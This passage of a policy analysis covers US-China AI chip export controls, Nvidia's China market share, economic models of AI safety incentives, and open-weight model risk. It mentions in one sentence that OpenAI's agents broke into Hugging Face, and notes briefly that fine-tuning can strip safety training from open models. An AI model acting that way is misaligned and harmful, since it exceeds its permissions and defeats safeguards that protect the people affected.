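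When Patel raised such cases, Huang answered that models built for Nvidia chips run worse on others and that Nvidia's market share was growing. He is probably right about universities, startups and most ordinary businesses. But rules for frontier AI would mainly apply to a couple of dozen rich laboratories, which can best afford to switch to other chips.

Chinese laboratories have not yet stopped using American technology. In 2024, developers trained 100 of 103 Chinese models on American hardware, according to AI Frontiers. In December 2025, a manager at the Chinese cloud company SuperCloud told Reuters that leading Chinese models still depended on Nvidia for training (Business Day, *Alibaba and ByteDance move to secure Nvidia’s H200 chips*, 2025). But the Beijing company Zhipu has since built its GLM-5 model entirely on Chinese chips, and Huawei is working on ways to run programs written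 for Nvidia's CUDA platform on other chips.

Chinese companies also have a reason to switch that Google and Anthropic lacked, because the US government might cut them off. If the chance of a cut-off is π each year and it would cost the company *L*, switching pays when

(*s* × *X* + π × *L*) × *T* > *F*

The risk of a cut-off can make it worthwhile to switch to worse chips. Suppose Chinese chips cost 10 percent more for the same work, so a company spending $5 billion a year on chips would pay $500 million more. If a cut-off would cost the company $4 billion and has a 20 percent chance of happening each year, switching avoids an expected loss of $800 million a year. The expected net gain is $300 million a year, enough to recover the $200 million cost of switching in eight months.

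### How Nvidia lost most of the Chinese market

Nvidia had about 95 percent of China's advanced chip market before the US controls tightened, according to ARY News' *US clears H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026). Estimates of its share since then differ, but all show a sharp fall. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (2026) gives figures from the investment bank Bernstein and the Chinese news site Guancha. *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (Baptista and Pan, 2026) gives a count by the market research firm IDC.

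| Who made the estimate | Period | Nvidia's share |
|---|---|---|
| Bernstein | 2024 | 66% |
| Bernstein | 2025 | 40% |
| Guancha, by number of chips | 2025 | 55% |
| IDC, by number of chips | First half of 2026 | 34% |
| Bernstein (forecast) | 2026 | 8% |
| Huang | May 2026 | 0% |

Huang's figure of zero seems to refer to official sales of Nvidia's data-centre chips. IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026, but did not specify which products they were or whether the count included smuggled chips. So Chinese developers were still getting many Nvidia chips when Huang declared the market lost.

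Huang blamed American policy. In October 2025 he told an interviewer that he couldn't imagine any policymaker thinking it a good idea to go "from 95% market share to 0%" (Fortune, 2025). The controls did come first, and they removed Nvidia's best products from the Chinese market. In April 2025 the US government also blocked the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules.

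That summer the US government allowed Nvidia to sell the H20 to China again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the aim was to keep Chinese firms "addicted" to American technology, according to Asia Financial's *Nvidia's Latest AI Chip For China Finds Few Takers*. By then the Chinese government had begun blocking purchases itself. In September its internet regulator ordered ByteDance, Alibaba and others to cancel orders for another permitted Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, according to The Decoder's *China orders Bytedance and Alibaba to cancel Nvidia AI chip purchases*.

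Some Chinese companies had already decided not to buy the RTX Pro 6000D because a banned Nvidia gaming chip was faster and cost less than half as much on the grey market.

In a May 2026 column for The Washington Times, the free-market campaigner Phil Kerpen blames both governments for Nvidia's losses, which fits the sequence of events better than Huang's account. But Kerpen treats the Chinese restrictions as retaliation, and Moore presents China's $47.5 billion state chip fund as a result of American controls. That fund is the third in a series that began in 2014, eight years before the broad controls. China's leaders already wanted their own chips before the controls gave them a stronger reason to.

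### Who is turning down the H200

Chinese companies still wanted the H200, despite Bessent's remark in November 2026 about a "paucity of orders" for it. Huang announced in March that many Chinese customers had placed orders and that Nvidia was restarting production, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia has received orders from Chinese customers for H200 GPUs* (2026). By May the US government had cleared about 10 Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but none had received any. Lutnick told senators that the Chinese government was stopping the purchases to keep investment in its own industry.

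Prices also suggest strong demand. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that by the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, three times the price a year earlier. It also reports that Chinese technology companies wanted the H200s that were being held in Hong Kong.

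Chinese companies have ordered about 6 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 cards, a weaker product that needs no special American license. The orders are worth about $70 billion, but the buyers expect only about 1 percent of the cards in the next few months, according to The Standard's *Nvidia China clients to get 1pc of ordered RTX chips*. Buyers who expect to receive only a small part of an order have reason to ask for more than they need, so demand is probably lower than the total, though even a fraction of it would be a lot of chips.

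The argument for dependence therefore fails regardless of CUDA, because the Chinese government won't let companies rely on Nvidia, even though they are willing to. Officials considered making companies buy a set ratio of domestic chips with each H200, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). In July 2026 they reportedly told companies that they could have limited numbers of H200s for training but should prefer Chinese chips for running finished models. This policy uses American chips where Chinese ones are weakest and gives Chinese chipmakers the work they can already handle.

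American policy could not easily change this. If the US dropped every export control, Nvidia could offer better chips, which Chinese officials might find harder to refuse, but they could still limit how many came in.

### What the US government could do with dependence

Daugherty compares reliance on American chips to the world's reliance on the dollar. But a foreign bank that handles dollars needs continuing access to the American financial system, so US officials can watch its payments and block future ones, whereas a chip keeps working without its maker's help. Just Security compares chips to generators, because the seller of a generator can't control what the buyer powers with it.

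Smuggling cases show that a seller learns little from the hardware itself. In October 2026 US authorities arrested the owner of a California server business. The indictment alleges that more than $300 million of servers went to China through Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork. According to *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for tracking chips, investigators in such cases worked out the route from shipping and payment records months or years later. An honest buyer leaves better records than a smuggler, but those records cover only the sale.

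Buying American chips doesn't commit a customer to American models. Nvidia's chips can run any developer's models, and many Western companies use them to run Chinese ones. White House officials have compared AI exports to Huawei's sales of 5G equipment, but Huawei's equipment ties the buyer to Huawei's software.

Cloud services resemble the dollar more than chip sales do, because a provider can check its customers, look for very large training runs and cut off service. For this reason, AI Frontiers and Just Security prefer renting out computing power to selling chips. The US government has since restricted that option with its November 2026 limits on renting to Chinese companies.

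China is not known to have accepted any limit on AI development because it needed American chips. Before October 2022, when Nvidia dominated the Chinese market, the two governments had no agreement on AI safety. The US government did not ask for one when it approved H200 sales. Through its screening conditions, it did obtain a concession about who may use the chips, but from companies, not the Chinese government. The Shenzhen pledge on military AI came just after the US government had tightened its chip rules, so more generous sales can't explain it.

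This record is weak evidence, because American officials have hardly tried to use chip sales as leverage. China's mineral controls show that a supplier can win concessions from countries that depend on it, but they worked because China was prepared to stop the supply. To get the same result with chips, the US government would have to threaten to stop sales, and the market would no longer be open in the sense its supporters intend.

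Threatening a cut-off would also weaken the dependence that gives the threat its force. In the formula above, each threat raises π, the chance of a cut-off, which makes switching more worthwhile. Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, have described Chinese firms responding to controls by designing American parts out of their products. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites their warning that this could make the controls less effective over time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a game-theoretic model in which very strict controls speed up a rival's own innovation, while very loose ones let evasion continue.

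A threat to stop selling chips might still be worth making once, to obtain something as valuable as inspections of Chinese data centres. But once China's own chips were good enough to replace American ones, it would need other reasons to keep the agreement.

Huang's other claims also weaken his case. He told Patel that it was "complete nonsense" to think China would lack AI chips, and that it already had enough computing power for the dangers Patel had in mind. If he is right, Chinese leaders would have little reason to fear losing Nvidia's chips. Huang can answer that dependence comes from software rather than a shortage of chips, but then the most the US government could threaten is to make Chinese laboratories pay to rewrite their code, which large ones can afford.

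### What sales might achieve anyway

Even if selling chips gave the US government no bargaining power, it could reduce smuggling, which would make China's chips easier to count. Kerpen argues that buyers who can get chips legally have less reason to use smugglers. Evidence from the grey market suggests this is true only when the legal chip is about as good as the smuggled one. Chinese buyers preferred a banned gaming chip to the permitted RTX Pro 6000D, and late in 2026 sellers were asking more than 20 million yuan for servers with banned Blackwell chips. Selling Nvidia's best products openly would put most of these smugglers out of business, but selling only older chips would not.

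Kerpen also claims that controls are futile because China needs only one smuggled chip to copy the design. Chinese engineers have had plenty of Nvidia chips to study, but their factories are short of the machines and memory needed to make such chips in large numbers.

Selling chips might also slow the growth of China's own chip industry. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, and nine of the 11 Chinese chipmakers that IDC tracks increased their shipments. The best evidence that Nvidia's absence helped them is that the Chinese government restricts imports of Nvidia's H200 chips partly because it fears the imports would hold back domestic chipmakers.

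How much Nvidia's sales would slow Chinese chipmakers depends on whether they are short of customers or supplies, and at present they seem to be short of supplies. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) cites an estimate that Huawei's production capacity was 5.3 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 and would fall to 2.2 percent in 2027. A company that can sell everything it makes does not lose much when a competitor arrives, so imported chips would mostly add to China's total. ChinaTalk's *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh* argues that foreign chipmaking tools matter more, because Chinese factories couldn't produce even their present output without them. Nvidia's sales could do more to hold Huawei back later, when it has more chips than buyers.

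Moore adds that controls cost American chipmakers $50 billion in sales each year, which leaves them less to spend on research. The sum is plausible, since it is about 13 percent of Nvidia's current annual revenue, the same share that China once provided. But Nvidia is not short of money. Its published results show revenue of $96.2 billion in one quarter of 2026, more than double the figure a year earlier, and its forecast for the next quarter assumed no sales of data-centre computing products to China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* also cites a study of 30 firms that found no harm to innovation from the controls.

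Huang also argued to Patel that turning China into an enemy was unlikely to make the world safer, and that American and Chinese researchers needed to agree on what not to use AI for. His point about researchers is good, but they can meet without chip sales. ChinaTalk calls his faith in dialogue naive and points out that a truce on hacking between Presidents Obama and Xi lasted "maybe three months". Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's best chips in those years, but that did not save the truce.

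Ending the controls would remove a grievance that Chinese officials raise at almost every meeting, which may be the greatest diplomatic benefit of an open market.

### More computing power for Chinese laboratories

The main drawback of selling chips is that Chinese laboratories could use them at once, while any benefit from dependence would take years to appear. If the Chinese government released the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, those chips would supply more than seven times the computing power of Huawei's Horinger data centre. They would also add about 13 percent to the computing power that the Institute for Progress estimates China can draw on.

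By the institute's figures, each doubling of compute is worth a little over three months of progress. If so, a 13 percent increase would shorten the American lead by two or three weeks, and three million H200s, the number that worried critics in early 2026, would shorten it by a little over two months. These estimates are rough because they assume that training compute would grow in proportion to total compute. One shipment seems unlikely to eliminate the American lead, contrary to what some opponents imply, but years of unrestricted sales could remove much of it. In Gan's model, near-equal computing power also makes an agreement to pause harder to keep.

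Chips are needed to run AI models as well as to train them. Patel told Huang that a million copies of an AI hacker are much more dangerous than a thousand, and that the number of copies depends on computing power. He also argued that the American lead had given Anthropic time to let companies fix their software before others could build a model like Mythos.

Huang replied that Anthropic had trained Mythos on a "fairly mundane" amount of computing power, and that China could make up for weaker chips by using more of them, since it has energy to spare. But spare energy only helps if China has enough chips to use it. When Patel asked how many Huawei had shipped in its record year, Huang answered "millions", while Guancha's figure for 2025 is 812,000. Huang also treated the danger as a threshold that China had already passed. He did not really answer Patel's argument that every additional chip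 allows more training or more copies of a model.

### If superintelligence is close

The value of a few months' lead depends on what AI will be able to do in those months. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (February 2026) uses this point to defend looser controls. It discusses an essay in which Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman wrote that chip policy depends largely on whether AI is heading for superintelligence or a long plateau. If superintelligence is near, they would tighten controls "to the limits of enforceability".

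Brookings accepted that strict controls might make sense if only the best American chips could produce superintelligence within a few years. But it judged that progress from larger models had "hit a wall", that leading models had become hard to tell apart, and that future gains would come from useful applications. In that case, controls would only give the high end of the Chinese market to Chinese chipmakers.

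Events in 2026 have undermined that premise. Within two months of the article's publication, Anthropic announced Mythos, which had found thousands of serious flaws in major operating systems. Later in the year, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Progress did not level off, and these systems were dangerous enough to worry both governments without being superintelligent. A lead of a few months can therefore matter for defence even if superintelligence is a long way off.

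Fast AI progress weakens the argument for keeping China dependent on American chips. Switching costs might keep Chinese developers on Nvidia chips for several years, but the US government would need much of that time to turn their reliance into agreed rules. If the most dangerous systems arrive within those years, Chinese laboratories will have had the chips before the US government gains influence from selling them. If those systems arrive much later, Chinese companies will probably have replaced Nvidia by then. Fast progress doesn't settle how strict export controls should be, however, because controls still push China towards its own chips.

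## Whether open competition would produce safe behaviour by itself

Some free-market writers expect competition to make AI safe in both countries, whether or not China depends on American chips. In the fullest version of this view, governments would remove trade barriers and write few rules. Customers would avoid careless developers, courts would make those developers pay for the harm they caused, and other companies would sell defences against the remaining threats. The US and Chinese governments would then have much less to negotiate about.

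Hardly anyone defends every part of this. Kristian Stout comes closest. In *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), he recommends abandoning export controls that don't achieve their aims, leaving open-weight models alone and letting "competition do the rest". But even he wants laboratories to tighten their security and someone to monitor the physical infrastructure.

### The case for leaving AI to the market

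The economist Tyler Cowen answered "Not much" when a friend asked what could stop AI or slow it significantly. Stout applies a similar argument to open-weight models. Anyone can copy a model file at almost no cost, and a developer that gives the file away has no sales for a government to block. US law would also make a ban difficult. American export rules generally don't cover software that a developer has published freely, and the emergency powers that presidents use for trade bans exempt informational materials. Courts relied on that exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok.

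*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) extends the argument to closed models. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew two models because of a US government order. The next day, the Chinese company Z.AI released an open-weight model and promised access without borders. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on one of Alibaba's. These releases show how quickly rivals could offer an alternative, but not how many customers American companies lost because of the order, since both models must have been in development before it.

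Graylin and Rosenwasser conclude that the United States can't stay ahead by denying its models to others, but they don't want to leave safety to the market. They favour offering American models to the world while regulating them at home, and cooperating with other countries on shared risks. They also argue that a country can regulate AI without losing the race. Chinese developers had registered more than 700 generative models with their government by the end of 2025 and were still competing near the frontier.

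These writers are right that nobody can recall a published model. But governments may still be able to slow development of the next one by limiting the supply of chips, and Stout himself accepts that export controls can buy time.

Restrictions can also protect companies that are already ahead. Stout argues that a ban on open-weight models would mainly benefit a few American developers, who would face less competition and less pressure to fix their own security. He cites Anthropic's disclosure that three Chinese laboratories had collected more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The company that runs a model can spot such accounts long before a regulator could, so Stout wants the company to be responsible.

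This is a good argument against banning cheap competitors, but a weaker one against a safety rule that applies equally to every frontier developer and exempts smaller companies.

The third argument is that open models help defenders. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter also signed by Nvidia, Google, OpenAI and well over a hundred other organisations, argues that defenders need models as capable as attackers' models, and that many teams working with open models will find and fix more flaws than a few closed developers can. Many of the signatories would profit from wider use of open models, but that doesn't make them wrong. Stout points out that a free model running on the device might protect the billions of devices that a $200-a-month subscription can't.

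Defensive tools only help if people use them, and the risk of losing customers and reputation has not been enough to make software companies secure their products. James Lewis, writing for the think tank CEPA, observes that much commercial software has flaws that attackers can exploit, and that for decades opponents have blocked mandatory safety standards by warning that they would slow innovation. Lewis thinks people exaggerate AI's dangers, and he opposed the controls on Anthropic's models, but he still wants the US government to require the use of AI tools to make software and networks more secure.

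Defence is also much harder in some fields than in others. A software company can send its users a fix within days, but nobody can develop and distribute a vaccine that fast. Wide access to AI therefore helps defenders less against an engineered disease than against a computer virus.

### Where customers do pay for safety

Competition makes some AI products safer. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that provides a language model and several competing businesses that build on it, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. A chatbot that gives bad legal advice loses its agency money and damages its reputation. An agency that pays for more safety training has fewer of these losses, so it can take business from its rivals.

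Tsoy finds that the agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profits, because each is trying to get ahead of the others. The company that provides the model may spend too little, because its safety work benefits every agency but it recovers only part of that benefit through the fees it negotiates.

These results apply to everyday errors, and Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. A travel agency's customers will notice if its chatbot gets the refund policy wrong, but they have no reason to notice, or pay more, if the underlying model is less likely to help a stranger break into a power grid.

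### The harm a developer doesn't pay for

The main objection to relying on the market is that a developer would bear only part of the harm from a catastrophe. Suppose a precaution costs *c* and reduces the probability of a catastrophe by Δ. If the catastrophe would cost the developer *W* and everyone together *H*, a developer that cares only about profit will take the precaution when

Δ × *W* > *c*

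The world as a whole would be better off with the precaution whenever

Δ × *H* > *c*

Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion, and a catastrophe would ruin it and do $10 trillion of damage in total. A precaution that costs $5 billion and cuts the chance of catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points would save the world an expected $20 billion but the company only $2 billion, so the company would not pay for it. An anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, described the result as "privatized profits but socialized harms".

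Opening trade would not change this. If access to Chinese customers made the company worth a quarter more, the precaution would save it an expected $2.5 billion, still half of what the precaution costs. New competitors might instead reduce the company's value. Either way, most of the harm would fall on people who neither own the company nor buy from it, many of them in other countries.

Courts could in principle make the developer pay for that harm, but only up to what the company owns. In the example, that is at most $1 trillion, which the company would lose in the catastrophe anyway, so the threat of a lawsuit would not make it more careful. Lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof". *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that these companies have no reason to buy insurance voluntarily, but that a government could require them to. They would then pay for the risk in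 advance through their premiums. An insurer would still need enough money to cover the loss, and a mandate is the kind of rule that a laissez-faire policy is meant to avoid.

Liability is even weaker across borders. Victims in either country would find it hard to collect damages from a laboratory in the other that had given its model away. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that companies also have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are widely spread, delayed or difficult to trace. The harm from a cyberattack by someone using a modified copy of a free model could be all three.

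Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply the same reasoning to businesses that use AI agents. Suppose a business can spend *B* on checking its agents' work, which leaves an amount of undetected damage *X*(*B*). If it has to pay for a share ℓ of that damage, it will choose the *B* that minimises

*B* + ℓ × *X*(*B*)

When ℓ is close to zero, checking saves the business almost nothing, so it spends as little on checking as it can. Catalini and colleagues therefore recommend raising ℓ through liability and insurance rules.

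More competition may reduce safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, when more companies share the same total resources, each puts a larger proportion into speed, and the finished AI is more likely to cause a disaster. Above a certain number of companies, achieving artificial general intelligence has a negative expected value for each of them, yet they all keep racing. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that dropping out wouldn't protect a company from a disaster caused by a rival, so it might as well try to win.

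In the model, giving each company more resources always speeds up development, but it can also make the result safer when there are few companies, because they have more to spend on safety. Chip sales might therefore do some good if they strengthened a few existing laboratories, but would probably do harm if they brought many more to the frontier.

### When companies slow down on their own

Even a company that doesn't care about other people may fear a catastrophe that would end its own profits. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. The heads of several other American AI companies soon supported the idea. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when companies that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention.

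The model has two companies. At every moment, each chooses a development speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (a full-speed race). If time is measured in years, a year at full speed adds one unit of capability. Safety, which covers both safety research and society's preparations, improves at a fixed speed *g* that is less than 1.

There is no danger while the more capable company stays at or below the safety level. Above that level, a disaster can happen at any time, at a rate λ (the hazard) that can rise as the company gets further ahead of safety. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits, whichever caused it.

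Until then, a company with capability *A*₁ and a rival with capability *A*₂ earns profits at the rate

e^(α*A*₁ − β*A*₂)

α measures how much a company gains from its own progress, and β how much it loses from its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both companies earn more when they advance together. They value future profits less than present ones, at a discount rate *r*.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In racing, both companies always go at full speed. In pacing, when the companies are level with each other and with safety, they advance only as fast as safety does. If one company is ahead, it may hold back while the other catches up. Either pattern is an equilibrium if neither company could do better by changing its strategy while the other kept to its own.

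Which patterns are equilibria depends on the hazard. If it is the same at any distance above the safety level, the results are:

| Hazard | Racing is an equilibrium | Pacing is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Low: below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Yes | No |
| Intermediate: from (1 − *g*)(α − β) to (1 − *g*)α | Yes | Yes |
| High: above (1 − *g*)α | No | Yes |

The lower limit comes from comparing the companies' profits when both pace with their profits when both race. Suppose they start level with each other and with safety. If both pace, their profits grow at a rate of *g*(α − β) without any danger, and the total value of each company's profits is 1 / (*r* − *g*(α − β)) times its current annual profit. If both race, profits grow faster, at α − β, but the hazard reduces their expected value in the same way as a higher discount rate, so the multiple is 1 / (*r* − (α − β) + λ).

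For example, if α − β is 0.10, *g* is 0.5 and *r* is 0.15 a year, pacing is worth 1 / (0.15 − 0.05), or 10 years of current profit. Racing is worth 1 / (0.05 + λ), which is 20 years of current profit with no hazard and 10 years when the hazard is 0.05. Both companies therefore do better by pacing once the hazard exceeds (1 − *g*)(α − β) = 0.05.

This is not the full equilibrium condition, because it compares only what happens when both companies do the same thing. A company whose rival keeps racing can't get the benefits of joint pacing by slowing down alone. Whether it should slow down anyway depends on α itself. If α is 0.20 and β is 0.10, racing remains an equilibrium until the hazard exceeds (1 − *g*)α = 0.10:

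| Hazard a year | Chance of disaster in 10 years of racing | Value of racing (years of current profit) | Value of pacing (years of current profit) | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 18% | 14.3 | 10 | Racing only |
| 0.06 | 45% | 9.1 | 10 | Both |
| 0.08 | 55% | 7.7 | 10 | Both |
| 0.12 | 70% | 5.9 | 10 | Pacing only |

At a hazard of 0.05, the companies are indifferent between racing and pacing, even though racing for a decade would bring a 39 percent chance of disaster. If two companies put the chance at 10 percent a decade, the hazard would be only about 0.01, so they would race. They accept such large risks because they count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if companies also counted the harm to society.

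At intermediate risk, both companies would prefer to pace themselves but may be stuck in a race. A common rule or an agreement could do a lot of good here, because it would move them to an outcome that each would then have reason to keep. An open market has no obvious way to get them there.

Faster progress in safety would also help. If *g* were 0.8 instead of 0.5, pacing would become possible at a hazard of 0.02. But safety improves by itself in the model, while in a real market somebody has to pay for safety research, and its benefits, like those of any precaution, go mostly to other people.

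Pacing is harder if companies can hide their progress. In another version of the model, each company sees its rival's new capabilities only after a fixed delay. During the delay, a company can race in secret and build a lead that its rival can't remove. At intermediate risk, pacing lasts only if the delay is short enough. With the numbers above and a hazard of 0.06, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives a maximum delay of 2.1 years.

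The limit is much shorter when progress by one company takes more business from the other. If α is 0.50 and β is 0.40, the limit falls to about six months, and racing remains an equilibrium until the hazard reaches 0.25. An open market could have this effect, because American and Chinese developers would compete for more of the same customers. But if β rose and α did not, racing would become less profitable for both companies, and pacing would be possible at lower risk. Whatever the effect of trade, companies could shorten the delay by letting an outside evaluator such as METR follow the progress of their unreleased models.

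Fudenberg and Koh think their results may also apply to competition between the US and China, but pacing would be hard for the US government to accept, because a company that is ahead might let its rival catch up to avoid a disaster, while American officials want their laboratories to keep their lead. The leading company may also find it more profitable to keep racing than to wait if AI is already far ahead of safety. The model has only two companies, and an agreement among the two dozen or so frontier laboratories would have many more ways to fail.

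### What open-weight models show

Open-weight models are the part of the AI industry closest to an open market, since they cross borders freely and American companies already build products on Chinese ones. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sets out their benefits and dangers. Concordia AI wrote it with Z.AI, which develops such models.

Free circulation of models has advantages for safety. Outside researchers can look for flaws and check a developer's claims, and some research into how models work requires access to their parameters. Security teams can adapt a model to their own systems without sending sensitive data to another company. Developers can build on existing models at much lower cost. For relations between the US and China, outside inspection may be the most useful of these.

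The developer gives up a lot of control in return. It can't see who is using a downloaded copy or what for. It can't withdraw the model, and users can ignore a new version that fixes a flaw. They can also remove the safeguards. Training a model further on a small number of harmful examples can undo its safety training, and an attacker can get the model to write those examples. Well-meaning users sometimes weaken the safeguards by accident when they adapt a model to their own work. Once a skilled team has published a version without safeguards, people without those skills can use it.

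Stout's plan would make the companies that provide access responsible for stopping misuse, but someone who runs a model on their own computers has no provider. The plan could still cover many people, because the largest open models need so much computing power that most users have to rent it. A hosting company could watch for abuse much as the developer of a closed model can. The plan would not cover a government or a criminal group with enough chips of its own.

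A more durable safeguard is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. Tse and colleagues report that models trained this way are much harder to turn to harmful uses later, although a user can still supply the missing information. In October 2026, Moonshot similarly removed data related to hacking before training Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The model scored 81.0 percent on the company's test of hacking skills, compared with 90.5 percent for a version without the safety measures, but did better than its predecessor.

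Moonshot's decision shows that a company in a very competitive market will sometimes hold back, but it is weaker evidence that competition was the reason. A week earlier, the Chinese government had proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malicious software, so Moonshot may have been trying to act before regulators did.

Z.AI also showed some restraint with its GLM-5.3 model. It let approved security partners test the model first, then widened access, and published the parameters only after it had finished its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues recommend staged releases like this for models with moderate risks, and no release for those that cross agreed danger thresholds. They think these thresholds should be lower for open models than for closed ones, because developers can't add protections to an open model after releasing it.

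But a single developer that ignores such limits can make a dangerous capability available to everyone. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) finds that private companies currently have limited incentives to develop strong safeguards for frontier open-weight models. This fits the argument about unpaid harm, since a company earns little by making strangers' copies of a free model safer.

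Developers can also reason that a release adds little danger if similar models are already available. That may be true of each release, but the small increases in danger can add up.

Commentators draw different conclusions from the spread of these models. Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI* considers a ban futile and recommends preparing for powerful free models that lack safeguards. In GZERO Media's *Why AI needs a global referee* (2026), the political scientist Ian Bremmer argues that wide use of Chinese models makes any one country's rules ineffective, so oversight has to be international. Both recommendations make sense. Governments can prepare for models already in circulation while trying to agree on which future ones developers should not publish. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes managing the risks of open-weight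 models as an "area of mutual interest", because no single developer can control them.

### What an open market would do for the four tasks

An open market would help with some of the four tasks of international governance more than others:

- Warning each other of incidents: an open market would help a little. Companies with customers in both countries would have more contacts there and more reason to tell those customers about a breach. They would also have reason to hide failures that might hurt sales, and only the governments could set up an official channel and decide what to report through it.
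- Sharing tests and safety methods: this is where open trade would help most. Chinese researchers could test closed American models through ordinary accounts, and customers in both countries would want to compare how often different models make mistakes. The tests for dangerous skills would remain risky to share.
- Keeping dangerous capabilities from third parties: an open market would spread defensive tools, but it would spread the capabilities too. It would not solve the problem of recalling a published model, and a developer that withheld one could lose customers to a rival that didn't.
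- Mutual limits on development: an open market would not provide these. Companies might slow down on their own if they saw a large enough danger to their profits, but neither government could count on the other country's companies to do so, or to keep doing so once racing looked profitable again.

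## Arrangements between full separation and free trade

An open market gives neither government a way to limit what the other country's laboratories do, while full separation leaves both with less to offer in negotiations and less ability to see what the other is doing. Some arrangements would keep some controls and still leave room for cooperation. Proposals include keeping safety talks separate from trade disputes, capping chip sales, renting out computing power instead of selling chips, building checks into the chips, and lifting controls in return for verified limits.

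### Keeping safety talks apart from trade

The easiest arrangement to set up leaves trade policy unchanged. MacCarthy and Schonander propose that American and Chinese specialists meet regularly to compare how they test models and reduce risks, without either side making concessions in return. The talks would exclude chip controls, Chinese access to American models and China's policy on open-weight models. This would prevent the Chinese delegation from using the talks to get chips and the American delegation from using them to hold back Chinese models.

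Governments that talk without making commitments have little to cheat on, but they can still send the wrong people. In Geneva in 2024, the US government sent technical experts led by White House and State Department officials. China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted to trade. MacCarthy and Schonander want both delegations to combine senior officials with specialists.

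The mismatch may have come from a disagreement about what the talks were for. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China treated the dialogue as part of a wider effort to stabilise relations, much like earlier climate talks, while the US treated it as a specialised channel for managing risk. In practice the two governments have not kept AI separate from trade, since they discussed it during a round of tariff negotiations in September 2026. But they can choose to leave chips out. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) noted that chip controls were absent from the May summit, partly because China's growing self-sufficiency had made relief from them less urgent.

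McGuire led AI policy towards China on President Biden's National Security Council. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he calls for the same narrow talks combined with the tightest possible chip controls. He expects Chinese leaders to refuse any serious limit on AI while they believe they can catch up, so he would close every loophole in the controls to widen the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24.

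An 18-month US lead is a lot to expect from chip controls. The Institute for Progress estimates that each halving of China's training compute adds a little over three months to the lead. At that rate, controls alone would have to cut China's training compute to about an eighth to produce an 18-month lead. Ending distillation as well would make that lead easier to reach, but stopping distillation depends mostly on how well American companies protect their models.

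McGuire's account of verification is also incomplete. He writes that nobody could verify an agreement made today, but that China would probably keep a later one because it would fear that superior American AI would detect violations. He doesn't explain how a better model would find a data centre that satellites and inspectors had missed. In Gan's model, a wider lead gives the country behind less reason to keep an agreement that preserves its weaker position.

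The case for starting narrow talks now doesn't depend on McGuire's strategy. The Carnegie Endowment considers a grand bargain on AI neither realistic nor desirable, but points out that concern about extreme risks now exists in both countries. Shanghai AI Lab, for example, has developed its own tests for such risks, and an Anthropic co-founder said the lab's results resembled his company's.

### Arms control under a trade embargo

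During the Cold War, the United States negotiated arms limits with a rival while denying it technology. In 1949 the US and its allies created CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, whose members agreed not to sell listed goods, including advanced computers and machine tools, to the Soviet bloc without each other's approval. Before CoCom ended in 1994, the US and the Soviet Union limited long-range missiles and missile defences (1972), banned intermediate-range missiles (1987) and agreed to cut their long-range nuclear forces (1991). None of these treaties required the West to lift its trade controls.

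Disputes over the controls did not stop the negotiations either. In 1987 it emerged that a Toshiba subsidiary and a Norwegian state company had sold the Soviet Union machine tools that could make quieter submarine propellers. Members of Congress demanded punishment and stricter enforcement, but the United States and the Soviet Union still signed the missile treaty that December. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 had led to a more serious break. President Carter responded to the invasion both by asking the Senate to delay its vote on an arms treaty and by restricting sales of grain and technology. Much as the invasion caused that break, disputes over Taiwan, rather than chips, have caused the clearest breaks in talks with China.

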